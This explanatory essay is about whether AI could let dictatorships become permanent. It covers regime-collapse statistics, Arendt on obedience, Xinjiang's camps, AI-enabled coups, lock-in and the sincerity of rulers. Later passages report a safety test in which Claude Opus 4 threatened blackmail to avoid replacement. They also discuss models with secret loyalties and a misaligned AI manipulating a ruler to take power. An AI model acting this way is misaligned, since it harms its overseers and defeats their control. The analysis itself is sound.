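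A 1.3-point drop in a regime's annual risk of collapse would not be small if it were real. A regime with a 3.7% risk each year has a 47% chance of lasting 20 years, and cutting the risk to 2.4% raises that chance to 62%. But 41 collapses are too few to detect such an effect reliably. Suppose half of the observations came from regimes that scored one point higher on digital repression, and that this lowered their risk by 1.3 points. That half would have about 17 collapses on average, and the other half about 24. If digital repression made no difference, chance alone would still produce a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. So the paper is equally weak evidence for and against the claim that digital repression prolongs regimes.

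The evidence is somewhat stronger for an effect on individual leaders, who are more likely to lose power to insiders than to popular uprisings. Yoo and Moon (2025), in *Digital Repression Beyond the Masses*, studied 81 authoritarian countries between 2000 and 2014 and found that autocrats whose regimes spread more disinformation online were more likely to stay in power. They argue that disinformation helps a ruler justify purges of rivals, and deters or silences elites who might organize against him or her. This is consistent with the weak result for regimes, because a ruler who survives a plot may only have stopped a colleague from taking over the same regime. But secure rulers may also find it easier to run disinformation campaigns, so it is hard to tell how much the disinformation helps them stay in power.

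*Information Control in Autocracies* (Talgatova, 2026), a review of research on censorship, propaganda, surveillance and repression, concludes that researchers still do not definitively understand how these practices affect regime stability in the long term.

Heavy digital repression has not saved every government that relied on it. Tunisia had one of the highest scores for digital repression in the data that Frantz and colleagues used, and protesters brought down its regime in 2011. Sudan and Bangladesh also scored highly, and their rulers fell after mass protests in 2019 and 2024, respectively. In Sudan, the army removed the president, Omar al-Bashir.

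## Replacing soldiers and officials, and whether a regime could become permanent

Heavy digital repression did not protect Bashir from his own army, but AI might end a ruler's dependence on enforcers by doing their work. If it could also do the work of officials and taxpayers, a ruler would need very little from anyone. Some researchers worry that such a regime could last forever.

### Why force depends on obedience

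In *Reflections on Violence*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt (1969) pointed out that governments have always been so much better armed than their people that improvements in weapons make hardly any difference to revolutions. The government's advantage lasts only while the army and police are willing to use the weapons. When they stop obeying, the weapons can change hands within hours, as happened in Hungary in 1956.

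Arendt used "power" to mean people's ability to act together, and "violence" to mean coercion with instruments such as guns. A totalitarian ruler still needs power in this sense, because the secret police and their informers have to cooperate. Slave owners also needed it, because their slaves outnumbered them. The owners kept control because they were organized and stood by one another.

Arendt allowed one exception, robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might let one man with a push button destroy anyone he pleased. She kept this passage when she expanded the essay into the book *On Violence*. The essay also quotes a prediction that robots would make human soldiers obsolete "within a very few years". That prediction was wrong by at least half a century, but her argument doesn't depend on when robot soldiers arrive.

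### The official who released 7,000 detainees

Enforcers can obstruct a ruler's orders without a mutiny. *‘Absolutely No Mercy’* (Ramzy and Buckley, 2019), a New York Times report on 403 pages of leaked Chinese government documents, describes the case of Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand, a county in southern Xinjiang. Nearly all of its 900,000 residents were Uyghur. When the mass detentions began, Wang built two large detention facilities and put 20,000 people in them. Then he quietly ordered the release of more than 7,000. The party detained and prosecuted him, and had his confession read aloud to officials across Xinjiang.

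In the confession, which he may have signed under duress, Wang said he had expected the detentions to deepen resentment and had worried that, with so many workers locked up, he would miss the poverty targets he needed to meet for a promotion. The party accused him of taking bribes and of forcing 1,500 families into unheated apartments in midwinter. So thousands of people may have left the camps partly because an ambitious official, who was not a dissident, was thinking about his career. An AI system running the same county would have had no career to consider, and would probably have released nobody unless its instructions allowed it.

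However, this check on the ruler was weak, and most of the people who carried out history's worst atrocities did as they were told. The authorities held up to a million people in Xinjiang's camps. Wang released less than 1% of them, having helped to lock people up in the first place, and the detentions continued. In 2017 the party opened more than 12,000 investigations into its members in Xinjiang for failings in the "fight against separatism", over 20 times as many as the year before. Radio Free Asia's *Former Uyghur official confirmed serving jail sentence for ‘two-faced’ actions* quotes a county employee who said that about 300 officials and police in Yarkand were later deemed "two-faced", the party's term for disloyal.

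Even so, the thousands of officials a ruler needs are all potential witnesses. A member of the Chinese political establishment leaked the documents about Wang to the newspaper, hoping that publication would stop the party's leaders, including Xi Jinping, from escaping blame.

### How AI could take over the work

A ruler would probably begin by using AI to watch the enforcers, as the police app in Xinjiang already did crudely. A language model could also read their messages and compare their reports with camera footage and prison records. That comparison would surely have revealed that 7,000 detainees were missing. This monitoring doesn't replace any enforcers, but it makes quiet disobedience much more dangerous for them.

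Machines could reduce the number of enforcers a ruler needs. Suppose a ruler has 100,000 soldiers and needs 50,000 of them to hold the capital. If slightly more than half refuse to fight, the government falls. But if armed drones let 5,000 soldiers do the same job, more than 95% have to refuse, and the ruler can choose the 5,000 in advance for their loyalty. Arendt's push button is the extreme case, in which the ruler needs no soldiers, but a ruler gains a good deal of security long before that.

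How much a soldier's conscience matters also depends on what the soldier still decides. A drone pilot who chooses each target can refuse to fire on a crowd. An officer who only approves targets that software has selected can refuse too, but has less time and sees less. If the officer sets only an area and a mission, and machines choose and attack the targets, nobody has to look at a particular person and decide to kill them.

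Administration may be easier to automate than soldiering because much of it is reading and writing. Wang's superiors sent him a vague order to "round up everyone who should be rounded up", and local officials had to turn it into decisions about particular people. A language model could apply one interpretation of such an order in every county, and few people would need to see the files. But the ruler would lose local knowledge that is hard to get, such as Wang's belief that the policy would cause resentment.

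Replacing workers would take longest, since it requires machines that can do most jobs in the economy, including physical ones. At present even a selfish ruler needs people healthy and educated enough to pay taxes, and those people can strike or emigrate. If most income came from data centres and automated factories, the ruler could tax or own those facilities, and the population would be an expense. There is already some evidence for a milder version of this logic. Xu found that Chinese counties slowed their welfare spending once surveillance made it easier to arrest opponents. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a related danger in democracies, where AI with human-level abilities could radically concentrate the economy and break democratic institutions. Carvalho calls this a tail risk, meaning that it is unlikely but would be very bad.

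Someone who wanted to seize power could use the same tools. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, start from the fact that plotters have always needed many people to cooperate, and argue that AI could remove this obstacle even in established democracies. They describe three ways it might happen:

- A head of state or general could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to one person and not to the law.
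- Someone involved in building the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which they would keep after an army or a ministry had adopted them.
- A small group could get exclusive use of the most capable systems and use them to plan the coup, develop weapons or hack the other side.

A dictator has as much reason as a parliament to worry about AI systems with secret loyalties. A colonel plotting against a ruler has to recruit other officers one at a time, and any of them may inform on him. But if every drone in an army runs a copy of the same model, a person who has tampered with that model may already control them all. Rulers have traditionally protected themselves by keeping several security forces that distrust one another. They could do something similar by buying AI systems from different developers, provided the systems didn't share a flaw.

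### What a permanent regime would have to prevent

Stable totalitarianism means a totalitarian regime that has removed the internal and external threats that could end it. This is much harder than surviving one crisis. If a regime's risk of collapse is $r$ each year, its chance of lasting $n$ years is

$$(1-r)^n$$

The dictatorships that Frantz and colleagues studied had an average risk of falling of just under 4% a year. At 4%, a regime has an even chance of lasting 17 years. If AI removed three quarters of that risk, it would have an even chance of lasting 69 years. For an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, the risk would have to fall to about 0.07% a year, less than a fiftieth of the average. Real risks change over time, so this is only a rough guide. A would-be permanent ruler therefore has to deal with almost everything that ends regimes: revolts, coups, succession, war, economic failure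 and competition from freer countries.

**Revolts and coups.** In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan argues that better surveillance would help to root out dissent but probably wouldn't make totalitarian regimes last longer, because their subjects rarely threatened them. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and after Stalin the Soviet government kept the country in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. If that is right, AI adds most to the security of ordinary authoritarian regimes, which do fall to protests. Coups are different, since colleagues would find it much harder to remove a ruler with reliable machine guards. By Svolik's count, coups removed two thirds of the leaders who lost power unconstitutionally.

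Caplan thinks totalitarian regimes have been weakest at succession. Nikita Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers. Deng Xiaoping reduced the role of Maoist ideology and in effect privatized farming. Mikhail Gorbachev's moderate reforms got out of control, and the Soviet Union broke up. In each case the regime changed because a new leader was unwilling to carry on as before. The danger came from sceptics inside the party who had hidden their doubts, and Caplan suggested that brain scans or genetic tests might one day screen them out.

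Regimes might now find it more practical to screen politicians with a language model that has read every message they ever wrote, but this probably would not have stopped Gorbachev. Historians still disagree about what he intended when he took office in 1985, and he may not have known himself. Screening can find people who already have doubts, but not people who will develop them later in a job with different information and pressures. North Korea has managed two successions without such technology by keeping power within one family, though two is a small sample.

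A ruler could instead try to avoid the problem, either by living much longer or by leaving an AI system in charge. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by Stephen Clare for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the second possibility. The system would control the army, the police and the surveillance network, and keep pursuing the dead ruler's goals.

### Lock-in

Lock-in means that a society's institutions or values become fixed for a very long time. The blog Cold Takes argued that this century could be the most important in history, but its post *Weak point in “most important century”* describes the blog's case for lock-in as "pretty hand-wavy" and says it linked only to informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel. Riedel later worked with Lukas Finnveden and Carl Shulman on *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, a much fuller treatment that 80,000 Hours calls the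 most extensive discussion it has seen.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman begin with the point that digital information need not decay. Human institutions drift because each generation learns the rules imperfectly from the one before. A computer file can be copied exactly, and the copies can be used to correct one another. Suppose there are three copies of an AI system, and between checks each has a probability $p$ of an error in a particular place. If the system always restores the version that at least two copies share, an error survives only if two or more copies are wrong in the same place, and the probability of that is at most

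$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 3p^2$$

If $p$ is one in a million, this is about three in a trillion, and more copies would make it smaller. The calculation assumes that errors are independent. Keeping copies doesn't protect against a saboteur who changes all of them or a bug in the original.

An institution that preserves its founders' goal may still not know how to pursue it, because the world changes and old instructions become ambiguous. The three researchers suggest storing a copy of an AI system that understands what the founders meant and consulting it when new questions come up. If a working copy's values begin to drift, the institution can replace it with the stored one. They conclude that an institution of this kind could last for millions of years or longer if advanced AI could be made to pursue goals faithfully, and if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set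 up the institution and give it the means to defend itself.

Each of those conditions is demanding. The argument seems sound as a claim about what is possible, so it isn't enough to reply that nothing lasts forever. But error correction preserves mistakes as faithfully as everything else. A ruler who described the goal badly, or whose engineers failed to make the system pursue it, would lock in something other than what they intended.

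### War, poverty and free neighbours

Nazi Germany is the clearest case of a major totalitarian regime that fell because it lost a war. Caplan thinks Hitler could have ruled for life with a less aggressive foreign policy. AI does not remove the danger of war for dictators in general. It could give one state a decisive military advantage, but that would put every other dictator in more danger. Nuclear weapons already protect some regimes from invasion, and AI might strengthen or weaken that protection depending on whether it helps defenders or attackers more.

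Poverty has threatened such regimes less than comparison with freer countries has. Caplan notes that communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions, and that conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began. Senior officials lost faith in their own system because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can prevent this by cutting itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it can't borrow ideas from abroad and falls behind until its neighbours can overwhelm it. Caplan therefore thinks totalitarianism would be most stable if it covered the whole world, since there would be no freer countries to compare it with and no neighbours to overwhelm it if it stagnated.

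AI could weaken this dilemma. An isolated government with capable AI systems could have them do its research, so it would not need to send scientists abroad or let officials meet foreigners. It might still fall behind if freer countries had better AI and more computing power. It would also have to make its own chips or keep buying them. Moscow's face recognition suppliers, for example, used American chips. A regime that relies on imported chips could lose access to them through an export ban, so it could not count on staying in power permanently.

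Scholars disagree about whether one country could get far enough ahead to escape competition. In 2006 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher and co-editor of the book, suggested that the first country to make a breakthrough in a technology such as AI might use it to subjugate the rest. Caplan replied that modern communications made it highly implausible that anyone could keep a monopoly on such a technology for long enough to do this. Methods do spread quickly between AI developers, but a lead of a few months might be enough if AI were speeding up its own development, a possibility Caplan did not consider in 2008.

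### Technicians and disobedient machines

If machines replaced soldiers, the people who built and maintained the machines would become the insiders a ruler had to worry about. For example, the engineer Nureli Abliz described from the inside how Xinjiang's surveillance platform worked. But technicians may be a weaker check than soldiers. Roger Berkowitz, in the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), accepts that drones need programmers and electricians, but argues that they can justify their work to themselves far more easily than someone who has to arrest or kill dissenters. There would also be fewer of them, so a ruler could watch them closely and pay them well. On the other hand, one engineer can disable thousands of machines, which would weaken a ruler far more than one soldier refusing to shoot. As AI gets better at maintaining AI, the number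 of technicians a ruler depends on will shrink.

The ruler would also have to trust the machines, and AI systems do not always behave as their developers intend. The system card for Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 (May 2025), a report on the model's safety tests, describes an example. Testers had the model act as an assistant at a fictional company and gave it emails implying that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

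Anthropic had designed the test to leave the model few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. Still, a ruler whose army ran on such a system would want to be sure they could replace it. A dictator would also be less able than a developer to notice such failures, because frightened subordinates tend not to report them. One participant in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argued that a person who uses AI to take over a country also makes it much easier for a misaligned system, one with goals its makers didn't intend, to take power for itself, because the person has to give the system enormous power and can't easily use other people to control it.

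The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a similar point about established dictators in *Nexus* (2024). An AI trying to gain control of a democracy would have to get past courts, legislatures, newspapers and many competing officials, while in a dictatorship it might only have to manipulate one distrustful ruler. Harari compares this with the Roman emperor Tiberius, who withdrew to the island of Capri and let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what information reached him. For a time Sejanus was probably the most powerful man in Rome. Tiberius eventually had him executed, but only because he learned of the danger from someone else and still had soldiers who would obey him. A ruler who got all his information from one AI system, and had replaced his soldiers with machines it controlled, would have no other source of warning and no soldiers to use against it.

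These are good reasons for a rational dictator to be cautious, but they may not keep the dictator's subjects safe. A ruler facing a mutiny might hand control to an AI system anyway, and a country run by a disobedient AI might be no freer. The reasons for caution would also disappear if developers learned to make AI reliably obedient, which most of them are trying to do.

### How likely it is

The published estimates of the risk are personal judgements, and they measure different things. The third in the table comes from *David Althaus's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

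| | Estimate | What would have to happen | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | About 0.3% | A leader or group gains a decisive advantage over rivals and entrenches its rule | Roughly the next century |
| Caplan | 5% | A world totalitarian government emerges and lasts at least 1,000 years | It emerges within 1,000 years |
| Althaus | Perhaps more than 1% | A totalitarian or fanatical regime controls a significant part of humanity's future and causes vast suffering indefinitely | None given |

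80,000 Hours multiplied three guesses to get a total of about 0.3%: a 25% chance that technology makes entrenchment possible, a 25% chance that someone then tries it, and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds. The second number looks low. About ninety countries are autocracies, and rulers have gone to great lengths to stay in power and even to prolong their lives. Kim Il-sung, for example, had transfusions of young people's blood. If the chance that someone tries were 90%, the total would be 1.1%. Clare had also written, in 80,000 Hours' *Why Orwell would hate AI*, that the chance was "much less than 1%", and Althaus cites an earlier figure from him of about 1 in 30,000. The 0.3% estimate is nearly a hundred times higher than that earlier figure, which suggests that it is very uncertain.

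Caplan's 5% covers ten centuries, so spread evenly it comes to about 0.5% per century, which is close to the 80,000 Hours figure for one century. In the passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Caplan puts the risk at 25% if the number of independent countries falls to one, and at 0.1% if the number does not fall. Nearly all of the 5% therefore comes from futures in which countries merge, which makes it mostly a judgement about world government, not AI. In a 2008 Econlib blog post, he warned that turning to world government to deal with other global catastrophes could prepare the way for a worse one. Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present system does.

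80,000 Hours gives such low odds of success partly because other countries would have strong reasons to resist. Althaus is less sure, because autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s and as Russia, China, Iran and North Korea do to some extent now. He guesses that autocracies produce 20% to 25% of the world's economic output, and thinks a coalition of them might keep a similar share of the future if defending territory stays easier than conquering it.

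A regime that only wanted to last in its own country would need far less than a decisive advantage over its rivals. 80,000 Hours lists this as one way stable totalitarianism could arise, but its 0.3% estimate seems to leave it out, so the chance that at least one country ends up with such a regime is probably well above that. Caplan would answer that free neighbours overwhelm a closed society in the long run. That was a reasonable lesson to draw from the Cold War, when new ideas had to come from people, but nobody yet knows whether it holds for a country where AI does the research.

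## Why rulers may believe they are acting rightly

A ruler who used AI to make a regime permanent might do so with a clear conscience. Some people would find that reassuring, but there is a short argument that they should not:

1. Rulers and officials often believe that coercion serves public order, safety, development or a moral ideal.
2. People who sincerely believe this can still do enormous harm. Mao Zedong meant the Great Leap Forward to make China prosper, and the famine it caused killed tens of millions.
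3. So learning that a ruler is not malicious is little reason to feel safe.

If malicious rulers are rare and other rulers do most of the damage, learning that a ruler isn't malicious only slightly lowers the chance that they will commit an atrocity. As an invented example, suppose that 5 out of 100 powerful rulers are malicious and all 5 commit an atrocity, while 19 of the other 95 commit one for some other reason. An unknown ruler then has a 24% chance of committing an atrocity, and a ruler known not to be malicious has a 20% chance.

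The first step is the hardest to establish, because rulers claim to mean well whether or not they do.

### The official case

China's government has explained the detentions in Xinjiang in a series of official policy statements called white papers. The State Council Information Office's *Vocational Education and Training in Xinjiang* (2019) describes fighting terrorism and extremism as a basic task of any responsible government. *Xinjiang Vocational Education White Paper* (2019), a report by the state broadcaster CGTN, says that extremists carried out several thousand violent acts between 1990 and 2016 and none in the nearly three years since.

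A later white paper appeals to development. According to China Daily's (2020) summary, it says extremists had urged people to reject Mandarin, modern science and job training, which left some of them with "outdated ideas" and in long-term poverty. The State Council Information Office's *CPC Guidelines for Governing Xinjiang in the New Era* (2025) also argues that every ethnic group's future depends on a strong and unified country.

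This argument is serious. Nearly 200 people died in ethnic riots in Urumqi, the regional capital, in 2009. In 2014, Uyghur militants with knives killed 31 people at a railway station in southwest China, and attackers with explosives killed at least 39 at an Urumqi market. Some Uyghurs had also gone to Syria and Afghanistan, and Xi Jinping told officials they might return as trained fighters. Any government would have had to respond, and teaching people a trade sounds kinder than putting them in prison. The violence also appears to have stopped.

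But the response was far out of proportion to the threat. Ramzy and Buckley describe the attacks as small and scattered and say they never endangered the party's control of the region. In 2014 more than 100 militants attacked a government office and a police station in Yarkand and killed 37 people, according to the government. The security forces shot dead 59 of the attackers. Three years later the county detained 20,000 people, or nearly 200 for each attacker. A far narrower campaign might also have ended the violence.

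The claims about welfare are hard to check because residents who dispute them risk detention. Exiles can speak more freely. In the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *UHRP Condemns White Paper Whitewashing 70 Years of Repression of Uyghurs* (2025), the group's director called the government's claim that it is preserving Uyghur culture "an absurd piece of nonsense".

The political theorist Daniel A. Bell, who has taught in China for many years, offers a more general defence of unelected government in *The China Model* (2015). Bell points out that most voters know little about policy and have little reason to learn, since one vote almost never decides an election. Their choices can also harm foreigners and future generations, who have no vote. Bell therefore favours elections for local government, but thinks a large country's top leaders should rise through examinations and decades of good performance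 in lower posts, a system he calls political meritocracy. He admits that China falls well short of this ideal, and that officials who never face an election can become corrupt or complacent.

Bell's criticisms of voters are largely fair, but his alternative depends on the system promoting able people and listening to them. Wang Yongzhi, who released 7,000 detainees partly because he feared the camps would deepen resentment, had a reputation as a seasoned administrator. The party accused him of paying superiors for his promotions. Either the system had promoted a corrupt official to run a county, or the accusation was false and it destroyed an experienced official who had noticed a problem with the policy.

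### Whether people want to be watched

Rulers can also say that their citizens want surveillance. The best evidence that citizens do comes from surveys about China's social credit systems, which reward or punish people and companies for how "trustworthy" they are. Most of these systems are local schemes that share data between agencies. A person on a blacklist may be unable to buy a train ticket or get a loan.

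Almost 80% of Chinese people support social credit in opinion surveys, according to SCCEI's *Information Control and Public Support for China's Social Credit System*, a research summary from Stanford. *China's Social Credit Systems and Public Opinion* (Kostka 2019) found the strongest approval among wealthier, better-educated and urban people. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that 76% of respondents saw a general lack of trust in Chinese society as a problem. People who have lived through food safety scandals and broken contracts have good reason to want a list of dishonest firms.

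Support for social credit falls when people learn that it can be used for repression. Xu, Kostka and Cao (2022), in *Information Control and Public Support for Social Credit Systems in China*, ran an experiment with 750 students at three universities. Some read about social credit being used to keep order, for example by punishing a drunk driver who caused an accident. Others read about it being used to punish a citizen who had criticized the government, some read about both uses, and a control group read about neither. Average support was 7.5 out of 10. Reading about the repressive use lowered it by 12%, to roughly 6.6, while reading about public order did not raise it.

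The drop was larger among students who got their information only from state media. Of about 650 state media reports on social credit, only one contained a sentence about possible political repression. Yet at least ten local governments had written rules for punishing petitioners or protesters into their social credit systems.

Support of 6.6 out of 10 is still high, so ignorance can't explain all of it. Fear might explain some of the rest, because a student who has just read that the system punishes critics has a new reason not to criticize it, even in a survey. The true drop in support may therefore have been larger.

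Researchers can reduce this problem with a list experiment. Half the respondents see three harmless statements and say only how many they agree with. The other half see the same three plus a sensitive one, such as "I support the party". If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.5, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive one, though researchers usually can't tell which ones. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024). More than 90% of respondents said they supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but estimated support in the list experiments was between 50% and 70%.

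Social credit is a less dangerous subject than the party itself, so the gap is probably smaller, and most Chinese people probably do support some version of it. But Liu found in *How Chinese Citizens See Social Credit* that party members, who may be more closely watched than most people, were slightly more opposed to its harshest measures. Kostka (2023) argues in *Digital doubters in different political and cultural contexts* that research on public support has overlooked a small but significant group of people in China, Germany, Britain and the United States who distrust such technologies.

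A ruler who reads that 80% of citizens approve may sincerely conclude that they want to be watched, although the ruler's own censors helped produce the figure. Even real majority support would justify little. For example, a survey of internet users about blacklists for bad debtors does not show whether Uyghurs consented to the camps.

### What officials say in private

If rulers only pretend to believe the reasons they give in public, they should sometimes drop the pretence among their own officials. Researchers can use leaks and opened archives to check whether rulers do this.

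The documents that Ramzy and Buckley obtained include 96 pages of internal speeches by Xi. He compared religious extremism to a virus and an addictive drug, and said it destroyed people's consciences. He also told officials not to discriminate against Uyghurs and to respect their right to worship, and he rejected the idea of eradicating Islam in China as "biased, even wrong". He was not speaking to a foreign audience, and in another passage he told officials to ignore foreign criticism.

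A second leak is more revealing because it includes transcripts of officials' largely unpolished speeches. Someone hacked police computers in two Xinjiang counties and gave the files to Adrian Zenz, a researcher at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation in the United States. In a May 2017 speech, Chen Quanguo, then the party secretary of Xinjiang, called the camps "humane" because detainees had air conditioning and meat every day. In the same speech, he told police to shoot dead anyone who ran even a few steps to escape.

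Zenz (2022) writes in *The Xinjiang Police Files* that he and other scholars had tended to treat the government's talk of terrorism as a façade for other aims. After reading the files, he concluded that Xinjiang's leaders had come to believe much of it, though they greatly exaggerated the threat. His conclusion carries some weight because he is a fierce critic of Beijing and was giving up his own earlier view.

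According to Zenz in ChinaFile, Zhao Kezhi, China's minister of public security, warned in a classified 2018 speech that separatist and related ideas had influenced two million people in Xinjiang, and that extremist religious thought had severely influenced more than two million in the region's south. He did not accuse these people of violence. A minister who counts millions of people as threats because of their ideas may well be frightened, but his fear is not evidence that they are dangerous.

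The leaks also show officials lying about their methods. Before Uyghur students came home for the summer of 2017, the authorities gave local officials a script for explaining where the students' families had gone. The officials were to say that the relatives were at a government school with free tuition and good food, and that this was "for their own good". But the document's title referred to the relatives with a party euphemism for people being punished. ICIJ notes a similar contrast between the leaked photographs of the camps and those taken on official press tours.

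Xinjiang's leaders probably deceived the public about what they were doing while believing at least some of their reasons for it. This combination is not unusual. Carnegie Endowment's *The Blank Spots* (2011) mentions that the Soviet archives contained plans to cover up the Chernobyl nuclear accident. Those plans show that officials were willing to lie, but not whether they believed in communism.

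However, leaders may not privately believe everything they say in internal speeches. Xi and Chen were trying to motivate the officials in front of them, and describing a frightening enemy helps with that. Even if they believed what they said about the threat, they also had other reasons to want control of the region. Xi set a long-term goal of attracting more Han Chinese settlers to southern Xinjiang, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Nihilism, Denialism, and Annihilation in New Xinjiang White Paper* emphasizes the region's importance for trade with the rest of Eurasia. Zenz accepts that counterterrorism was partly a cover for aims such as assimilation.

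### The Soviet archives

Stephen Kotkin, a biographer of Stalin, told Noden (2016), in *Tracking Stalin's Rise to Murderous Tyrant*, that declassified documents show Stalin and other communists speaking the same way in private as in public. Kotkin thinks Stalin held deep convictions and combined a sincere commitment to social justice with ruthless decisions.

The historian James Harris reaches a similar conclusion about the Great Terror, in which Stalin's government executed about 750,000 people between 1936 and 1938. In The Conversation's *What Stalin’s Great Terror can tell us about Russia today*, Harris writes that historians expected Stalin's private papers to contradict his public image as a loyal follower of Lenin, but the papers were consistent with it. Most of the victims were ordinary workers and peasants who posed no challenge to Stalin's power. Harris argues that fear drove the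 killing. Stalin set production targets that nobody could meet, then took the resulting breakdowns and complaints as evidence of sabotage. His intelligence services also warned of invasion by capitalist coalitions that did not exist.

Kuromiya (2017), reviewing the book in which Harris develops this argument, calls it an apologia for Stalin. Hundreds of files in Stalin's personal archive are still classified, and the authorities have blanked out pages in many of the released documents. Harris apparently had no access to the archives of Soviet counter-intelligence, which would show how successful it was against foreign spies. Kuromiya also asks who created and managed the intelligence system that supposedly misled Stalin.

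Everyone around Stalin had reason to talk like a believer even in private, since a careless remark could get them shot. The match between their private and public language is therefore weak evidence that his colleagues believed what they said. It is better evidence about Stalin, who had much less to fear from being overheard, and it is hard to see why he would have kept up an act for three decades. He probably believed in communism, but it is much less certain that he believed in each of the conspiracies he punished.

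### Convenient beliefs and cynical officials

Kuromiya's question about the intelligence system applies to other rulers too. Someone can sincerely hold a belief that they have protected from every test. Chen told officials that Xi had sent him to Xinjiang to make it stable, not to get rich, and he had offered to stay for ten years. It suited a man with that mission to believe that the danger was great and the camps were decent. Under a police plan from one prefecture a few months later, the camps were to prevent heatstroke with mechanical ventilation, boiled water and mung bean soup. The plan did not mention air conditioning.

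Chen may have been lying about the air conditioning, or his subordinates may have told him what he wanted to hear. Zenz suggests that leaders project what they hate in themselves onto an enemy and then see themselves as kind, but this would be very hard to test. A simpler explanation is that after the party punished thousands of officials for insufficient zeal, few others wanted to bring Chen bad news.

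Sincerity therefore comes in degrees, and one way to judge it is by how a ruler responds to unwelcome evidence. Someone who cared mainly about preventing violence would want to know whether the camps were causing resentment, but Chen's administration treated that worry as disloyalty.

The people who carry out a policy may believe in it much less than their leaders do. The essay *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* notes that even fanatical movements include conformists and cynical opportunists as well as true believers. Wang privately doubted the campaign, but he told a rally in Yarkand to destroy terrorists "root and branch," which made him seem more zealous than he was.

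It is sometimes impossible to tell from outside whether an official believes what he says. Memetsalijan Seley, a Uyghur and the second most senior police officer in Konasheher county, called Uyghurs who supported independence "scumbags" in a speech. He confessed that he had once been "bewitched" himself, and said that he no longer cared whether his food was halal. He may have meant all of it, but a Uyghur officer in his position had strong reason to say it even if he didn't, since according to the files more than 12% of the county's adults from ethnic minorities were in some form of detention.

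### Why harm can feel right

The psychologist Roy Baumeister argued in *Evil* (1997) that people believe a "myth of pure evil", in which wrongdoers are outsiders who hurt innocent people for pleasure. Victims often see wrongdoers this way, but perpetrators usually think they had a reason or were responding to an attack. Baumeister identified four main roots of evil: wanting money or power, wounded pride, idealism and sadism. He thought sadism accounted for only a small part of evil.

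Idealism is particularly dangerous in Baumeister's account because it removes a restraint. Guilt may hold back people who steal for themselves, since they usually know they are breaking a rule, but people who hurt others for a noble cause may feel guilty if they don't do it.

Alan Fiske and Tage Rai went further in *Virtuous Violence* (2014), arguing that most violence is morally motivated, meaning that the people who commit it feel it is right or even required. In their theory, people use violence to create or repair relationships that they think ought to exist. A father who beats a disobedient child may feel that he is upholding proper authority, and a mob that drives out a minority may feel that it is protecting its group's purity. Chen's demand for obedience fits the authority pattern, and Xi's comparison of extremism to a contagious virus fits the purity pattern.

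"Most violence" is a very strong claim, and it depends partly on how broadly one defines morality. Perpetrators can also make up a moral reason afterwards. Much of the evidence concerns families, gangs and soldiers, so it can't show what any particular head of state believes. But it removes one reason to doubt that rulers are sincere, namely the belief that nobody could do such things and feel good about it.

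Many of the people involved may have no strong feelings about the victims. Hannah Arendt coined the phrase "the banality of evil" after watching the trial of Adolf Eichmann, who organized the transport of Jews to the death camps and seemed to her an ordinary man following instructions. The Xinjiang files contain many examples of officials following instructions in this way. Nursing mothers had a year's grace before detention, and inspectors reprimanded one township for waiting until eight days after a mother's year had ended to begin investigating her.

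Eichmann was a convinced Nazi who played the obedient clerk in court. In *Eichmann Before Jerusalem*, the philosopher Bettina Stangneth used recordings and notes from his years in Argentina, where he talked freely with other Nazis, boasted about his work and regretted that it was unfinished. Private records can therefore show more conviction than public ones, as well as less.

AI may make it easier to do harm without thinking about it. The Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) uses the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury's term "moral outsourcing" for shifting blame from people to an algorithm. Officials in Xinjiang, who heard that "computers cannot lie", had a similar way to shift blame. An officer can detain someone because software recommended it, without hating the person or even having an opinion about them.

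### Coercion for the victim's own good

The script for the returning students included an answer for those who asked whether their relatives had committed a crime. Officials were to say that the relatives had not, but that unhealthy thoughts had infected them and they could be free only once the "virus" was gone.

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin described this way of thinking in a 1958 lecture, *Two Concepts of Liberty*. It begins with the reasonable idea that people can be slaves to their own impulses. A gambler who wants to stop, for example, may feel freer if a friend takes his wallet away. From there one can conclude that each person has a "true" self, which is rational, and that freedom means being governed by it. On this view, if a party or a ruler knows what the true self wants, forcing someone to do it is not coercion, because the person "really" wants it.

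Berlin accepted that it is sometimes right to force people to do something for their own benefit, such as sending children to school. He objected to redefining that force as freedom. A government that admits it is coercing people has to explain why the benefit justifies the coercion, while one that thinks it is liberating them sees nothing to justify. The philosopher Charles Taylor replied in 1979 that people can be wrong about what they want most, and that this doesn't mean the state knows better. His reply is a good defence of the idea that freedom is partly internal, but it doesn't support a ruler who claims to know everyone's true self.

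In *The Humanitarian Theory of Punishment* (1949), C. S. Lewis worried about states treating offenders as patients. He argued that a punishment ends when the offender has had what he deserved, but a treatment lasts until the experts say the patient has recovered. He thought a tyranny sincerely exercised for its victims' good might be the most oppressive kind, because a robber baron's greed may at some point be satisfied, but "those who torment us for our own good will torment us without end".

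Chen's speech is close to what Lewis feared. In it, he said that the detainees could not go home because problems appeared whenever people were let out, and that some might not be properly transformed even after three or five years. Most had committed no crime, so they had no sentence to finish.

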